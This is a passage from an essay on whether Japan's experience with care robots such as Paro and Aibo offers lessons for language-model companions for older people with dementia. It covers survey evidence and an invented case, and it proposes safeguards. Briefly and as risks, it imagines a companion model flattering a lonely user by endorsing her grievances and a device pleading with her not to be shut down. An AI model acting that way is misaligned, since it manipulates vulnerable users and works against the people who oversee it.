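The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson makes a more political criticism. A government blueprint from Shinzo Abe's first term as prime minister described a future Japan in which robots had solved the problems of ageing and labour shortages. According to The Japan Society's review of her book, Robertson found similarities between the blueprint and wartime propaganda, and saw the plan as "advanced technology in the service of traditionalism". One roboticist told Šabanović that robots were succeeding in Japan partly because foreign workers make people nervous. Several of Robertson's articles also name Shinto as a main reason Japanese people see robots as benign living things.

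*Staging the Robot*, based on 14 months in Japanese and British robotics laboratories in 2022 and 2023, describes how officials, companies and the media continue to promote care robots as already reliable, often without considering the people who are supposed to use them.

These critics explain where the image came from, but Japanese people could still feel warmly towards robots. Even a recent tradition can shape how people feel, and decades of friendly robots in comics and on television may have created a warmth that Shinto didn't. That would matter for other countries, because a government can copy a publicity campaign much more easily than a religion.

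### What people in different countries say

Surveys have not found Japanese people to be uniquely fond of robots. In *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) gave 467 people from seven countries a questionnaire that scores negative attitudes toward robots from 1 to 5, with higher scores more negative. On interacting with robots, Americans were the least negative, at 1.49, followed by Britons at 1.67 and Japanese at 1.75. Germans scored 2.10 and Chinese 2.17. On robots and emotion, the Japanese average was the most negative, at 2.84, though most differences on that part were not statistically significant.

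The researchers concluded that the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. Their figures support the stereotype somewhat more than this conclusion implies, because the gap between Japan and the United States on interaction could be due to chance, while Japanese participants were clearly less negative than German or Chinese participants. But about half the participants came from online Aibo communities, including 63% of the Americans and 60% of the Japanese but only 38% of the Germans, which may make the Americans and Japanese seem more positive than their compatriots are.

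Other surveys have produced conflicting results. *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005) found that Japanese participants were significantly more concerned than Chinese and Dutch participants about how robots might affect society. *Differences on social acceptance of humanoid robots between Japan and the UK* (Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn) found that British people felt more negative about humanoid robots than Japanese people did. Tatsuya Nomura, who now sits on the Consumer Commission's AI panel, worked on all three surveys, so the disagreement isn't simply between rival research teams.

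People may also say what they think their culture expects. MacDorman and colleagues therefore gave both a questionnaire and a test of automatic associations to 479 academics at an American university and 237 at a Japanese one. Participants used the same two keys to sort silhouettes of robots and people and to sort pleasant and unpleasant words. If someone is faster when "person" and "pleasant" share a key, the two are presumably more closely linked in their mind.

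The Japanese academics reported slightly warmer feelings towards robots. Among men, the difference was about half a point on an 11-point scale. In the sorting test, both groups linked people with pleasant words more strongly than they did robots, and by almost exactly the same amount. In a second sorting test, the Americans linked robots to weapons somewhat more strongly than the Japanese did. The Japanese sample was 95% male and everyone was an academic, so these results are weak evidence of how an 82-year-old woman would feel about robots.

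The best evidence for the cultural thesis comes from experiments on robots that look or act human. In *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots*, Castelo and Sarvary (2022) showed each of 200 Americans and 193 Japanese people one of four pictures and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how comfortable they would be during an interaction.

| What the picture showed | Americans | Japanese |
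|---|---|---|
| A woman | 8.35 | 7.42 |
| Kuri, a simple home robot | 6.77 | 6.97 |
| The same woman, labelled as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| Nadine, a robot built to look like her | 3.34 | 5.19 |

Japanese and American participants were both least comfortable with Nadine, but comfort dropped much more among Americans. Japanese participants also rated robots as more lifelike, and people who did so tended to be more comfortable with them. In another experiment, describing Pepper as able to understand and express emotion made American participants, but not Japanese ones, less comfortable. Japanese participants were not more comfortable than Americans with simple robots, and in the first experiment Americans were more comfortable with two of them.

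Paro, a robot seal, is one of the simple robots, so this difference is unlikely to explain how Japanese people came to live with it. The difference may matter more for a language model that talks about its feelings.

The evidence on chatbots is also mixed. Psychologists at a Canadian university asked 360 American, 314 Chinese and 310 Japanese adults how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a chatbot, a stranger or a friend. Compared with talking to people, talking to a chatbot appealed most to the Chinese participants, followed by the Japanese and then the Americans. A greater tendency to see technology as humanlike statistically explained part of the difference.

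The psychologists then had participants read an exchange after which someone reported feeling very close to their conversation partner. Some participants learned that the partner was a human and others that it was a chatbot. American and Japanese participants approved less of the bond with the chatbot, by similar amounts, while Chinese participants hardly distinguished between the two. So Japanese people may expect to enjoy a chatbot more than Americans do but be no more accepting of someone else's attachment to one. Nobody in the research talked to a chatbot, and it measured general attitudes rather than the views of people with a companion at home.

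Culture seems to affect how people feel about humanlike machines, but no consistent national difference has emerged for robots in general. Nationality may also be too crude a measure. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people's own cultural values predicted their acceptance of robots better than their country did.

Accepting a machine doesn't protect anyone from it. A care worker doesn't need Shinto beliefs to notice that a resident has stopped eating, and staff in a Danish nursing home also had to work to make pet robots part of life there. If Japanese users are less uneasy about a machine that seems to feel, they may need more protection from exaggerated displays of feeling, because discomfort is less likely to put them off.

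### Two women of 82

An invented case helps show what each practice depends on. Haruko is 82, has mild dementia and lives alone. Her son has given her a small talking device that runs on a language model, remembers its conversations with her and sits beside her bed. He pays the subscription and visits for three hours on Sundays. A home helper comes for an hour three times a week.

Fumi is the same age and has the same degree of dementia, but she lives in a care home. Three times a week, a care worker brings Paro to her, sits with her for 15 minutes, and then takes it away.

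### Attachment when someone else is around

Nobody at the care home minds that Fumi is delighted to see Paro. If she starts skipping lunch to wait for it, a care worker will probably notice that day and can bring the seal to the table or suggest a walk. Her attachment is acceptable because someone else can see how it affects the rest of her life and can offer her other company. Staff at Sakura were most uneasy about Ito when she was alone with Paro in her room, where no one could do either.

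Haruko's son sees a cheerful mother on Sundays. He doesn't see that she talks to the device until one in the morning, or that she hasn't phoned her sister for a month. Even if he lived with her, he could miss the most important change, because it might be in what the device tells her. Unlike Paro, which can't take sides in a quarrel, a language model trained to please its user can agree every night, in thoughtful-sounding language, that the sister is selfish.

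Haruko's device also differs from Paro in being available when people most need someone. Khan and Blagrove point out that a distressed user at three in the morning is tired and alone, which is when people look for the figure they are attached to. If Fumi is frightened at that hour, Paro is in a cupboard and a night worker comes. Haruko can start talking to her device, so it is much better placed than Paro to become the one she turns to first.

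A language-model companion used alone therefore doesn't meet the condition that made attachment to robots tolerable. Limiting the minutes of use wouldn't bring in another person. A weekly note to someone Haruko has chosen would be more useful. It would report how late she used the device and whether her usual pattern had changed, but nothing she said. The company could also train the model to encourage a call to her sister instead of judging the quarrel. If Haruko says she has fallen or has chest pain, the device should connect her to a person as well as reassure her.

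These measures are only partial substitutes. Care staff near Osaka realised how much RoBoHoN had calmed one resident only after researchers took it away. Even staff who are there every day can miss what a machine means to someone, and a weekly report of bedtimes will show less than they see.

### Pretence when the machine is plainly a machine

Paro can't say that it loves anyone, so it never contradicts the evidence that it is a robot. Aibo's owners could likewise enjoy treating the dog as alive because they knew it was a robot and nothing it did in play changed that.

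Haruko's device also has a plug, and she may well call it "the machine" when her son asks about it. But it talks, so it can tell her "I thought about you all afternoon," a false statement of a kind that neither Paro nor Aibo could make. Seeing the charging cable doesn't show her that the statement is false. Her dementia makes this worse, since she may forget her son's explanation but keep the impression that the device missed her.

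A notice telling users they are talking to an AI would address only part of the problem, perhaps a smaller part in Japan than elsewhere. Castelo and Sarvary's Japanese participants were more likely than Americans to think that robots have a mind, a soul or consciousness. Users who think a machine might have a mind can accept that their companion is a machine and still worry about leaving it alone.

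So what the companion says has to be consistent with what it is. A rule could forbid it from claiming feelings, a body, a family or a day spent waiting, unless the user has clearly asked for fiction and can keep in mind that it is fiction. If Haruko asks whether the device is lonely while she is out, it could tell her that machines don't get lonely and ask how her day went. That answer is kind enough to repeat if she asks every day.

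Following the rule would sometimes work less well than the judgment of a good care worker, who can look at a resident's face and choose what to say. If a resident asks every evening where her dead husband is, the device could ask her to talk about him without inventing a story that he is at work. It is doubtful that a language model could be trusted to know when she needs more than this, so repeated questions of this kind are a good reason to involve someone who knows her.

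Families can undermine the condition too. Haruko's son might choose a voice like her late husband's to please her. Since she may soon lose track of who is speaking, his choice would remove one of the few continuous reminders of what she is talking to.

### A mediator for vulnerable users

Fumi uses Paro for 45 minutes a week over three sessions, and a staff member mediates each one, sitting with her throughout.

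If Haruko is awake for 16 hours a day, her device is available to her for 112 waking hours a week. Her son and the home helper are there for six of those hours, or about 5%, so they could not supervise most of her use even if they did nothing else during their visits. Her son could read the transcripts, but that would take hours, and she could no longer complain about him to the device in private.

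The Japanese practice also covered fewer robots than the fieldwork might suggest. According to Šabanović, private buyers had bought about 60% of the Paros sold in Japan by the time she wrote, and care institutions and museums had bought the rest. Some of those buyers no doubt lived with a spouse or had a daughter nearby, but many probably used Paro with nobody watching. This may have been harmless, since a robot seal can't do very much, or some owners may have withdrawn from other people without anyone recording it. Most of the fieldwork took place in institutions, so it can't show which happened.

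Staff can mediate without sitting next to the robot. At the hospital near Tokyo that adopted a donated Aibo, a nurse had to go looking for it when the Associated Press visited. Having staff nearby protects patients there, and a home device could reproduce some of that protection. Its software can stop at a set bedtime, end the conversation when Haruko says goodbye, block purchases and alert a named person if she repeatedly sounds frightened.

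Even with those controls, the company shouldn't be the only judge of how she is doing, because it earns money from her subscription and so has a reason to find that she is fine. Someone outside the company, such as her care manager, could talk to her every few months about whether she still enjoys the device and what she has stopped doing since it arrived. Long-term care insurance or her family would have to pay for this. Without these conversations, a companion for someone with dementia has no mediator of the kind used in Japanese care homes.

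Her son is an obvious candidate, but he may be slow to see a problem if the device means fewer anxious phone calls during meetings. Since Haruko's dementia is mild, she can probably still say who should be told about what, and what should happen if she becomes attached to the device but it starts to upset her. Her family should ask her now and ask again as her condition changes, so that a later decision to remove the device could rest partly on her wishes.

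### Repair or a farewell

Shibata told a woman who had bought a Paro that it would probably "live for 10-20 years". If the Paro at Fumi's care home breaks, the home can send it for repair or buy another, and Fumi may not notice the difference. Owners of the first Aibo did notice the difference, but they could turn to A-FUN for repairs after Sony stopped offering them.

Haruko's device might start behaving differently much sooner. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for less than two years. A company can replace the model overnight while the plastic body on her bedside table looks the same.

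Repair ought to be easier than it was for Aibo in one respect, because nothing in a language model wears out. If the company kept a copy and let somebody run it, Haruko's companion could carry on for as long as someone paid for the computers, with no need for donor robots. But permission, money and a safe way to hand over her conversations are missing. A contract could require the company, before launch, to deposit the model and its settings with a third party that could run them for existing users if the service closed. Large companies would resist if the same model powered their other products, and a start-up might not have enough money to keep the service going. Both could at least be required to give several months' notice and keep the old version running during that time.

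A farewell is harder for Haruko than it was for most Aibo owners. A notice on her son's phone doesn't help her, and if she forgets an announcement from the device, she might be shocked again each time she hears it. The family and the home helper would probably do better to reduce the evening conversations gradually and replace some of them with visits or calls. To do that, they need to hear about the closure well in advance, and the company needs to make sure the device doesn't plead with her to stop it.

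Haruko may also leave first, either by moving into a care home that doesn't want a microphone in a shared room or by dying. Aibo owners worried about this and made promises to each other. A company can plan for it by letting her decide whether her son may keep the conversations, and by deleting them if she never says.

In Japan, a robot maker's obligations to owners were always mostly moral. Relying on the maker's goodwill was tolerable when an independent repairer could step in. The case for a legal duty is much stronger when only the maker can run a language-model companion.

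### Are robots a poor precedent?

Some readers will think this comparison is a mistake. Only about 2,000 Paros had sold in Japan when Šabanović wrote, whereas more than half of the people in the Consumer Commission's preliminary survey had used AI. The most devoted robot owners were unusual people, and promoters helped create the machines' reputation. Londoño and colleagues warn that findings about one kind of robot don't necessarily apply to another, because people judge a machine by the task it performs. They were comparing robots that deliver supplies with robots that lift or monitor patients, and these surely differ less than a robot seal and a fluent conversation partner do.

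Khan and Blagrove agree with earlier reviewers that research hasn't shown any relationship with a robot to be attachment in the developmental sense. If that is right, Japan's experience may be evidence about fondness, habit and grief, but not about what happens when someone makes a machine their main source of safety. A government could therefore be badly wrong to assume that people will cope with language-model companions because they coped with Aibo.

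That is a good argument against treating the robots' record as reassurance about language-model companions. It is still useful to ask what protected the robots' users and check whether companion users have the same protection. Some risks come from how users and companies behave, and they remain however well the product converses. A resident might not stop using Paro by herself, so it helped that a care worker could take it away, and Haruko might not stop by herself either. A company that controls a product's only server can abandon its customers, whether the product is a robot dog or a language-model companion.

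Robots also provide evidence that chatbot research can't yet supply. The main experiments with language models lasted about a month, while some Aibo owners have bought their robot, lived with it for years, had it repaired when it broke down, and eventually parted with it. Policymakers should consider these owners' experience when deciding how much notice a company should give before it ends a service. But Aibo doesn't talk, so they should prefer the chatbot experiments when deciding what a companion may say at the end of a conversation.

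The sceptics are right on some questions. No care worker in Japan ever had to decide how Paro, a robot seal, should answer a resident who said she wanted to die. A company that has to decide this for a language model will learn nothing about it from Paro, and should ask the people who run crisis lines.
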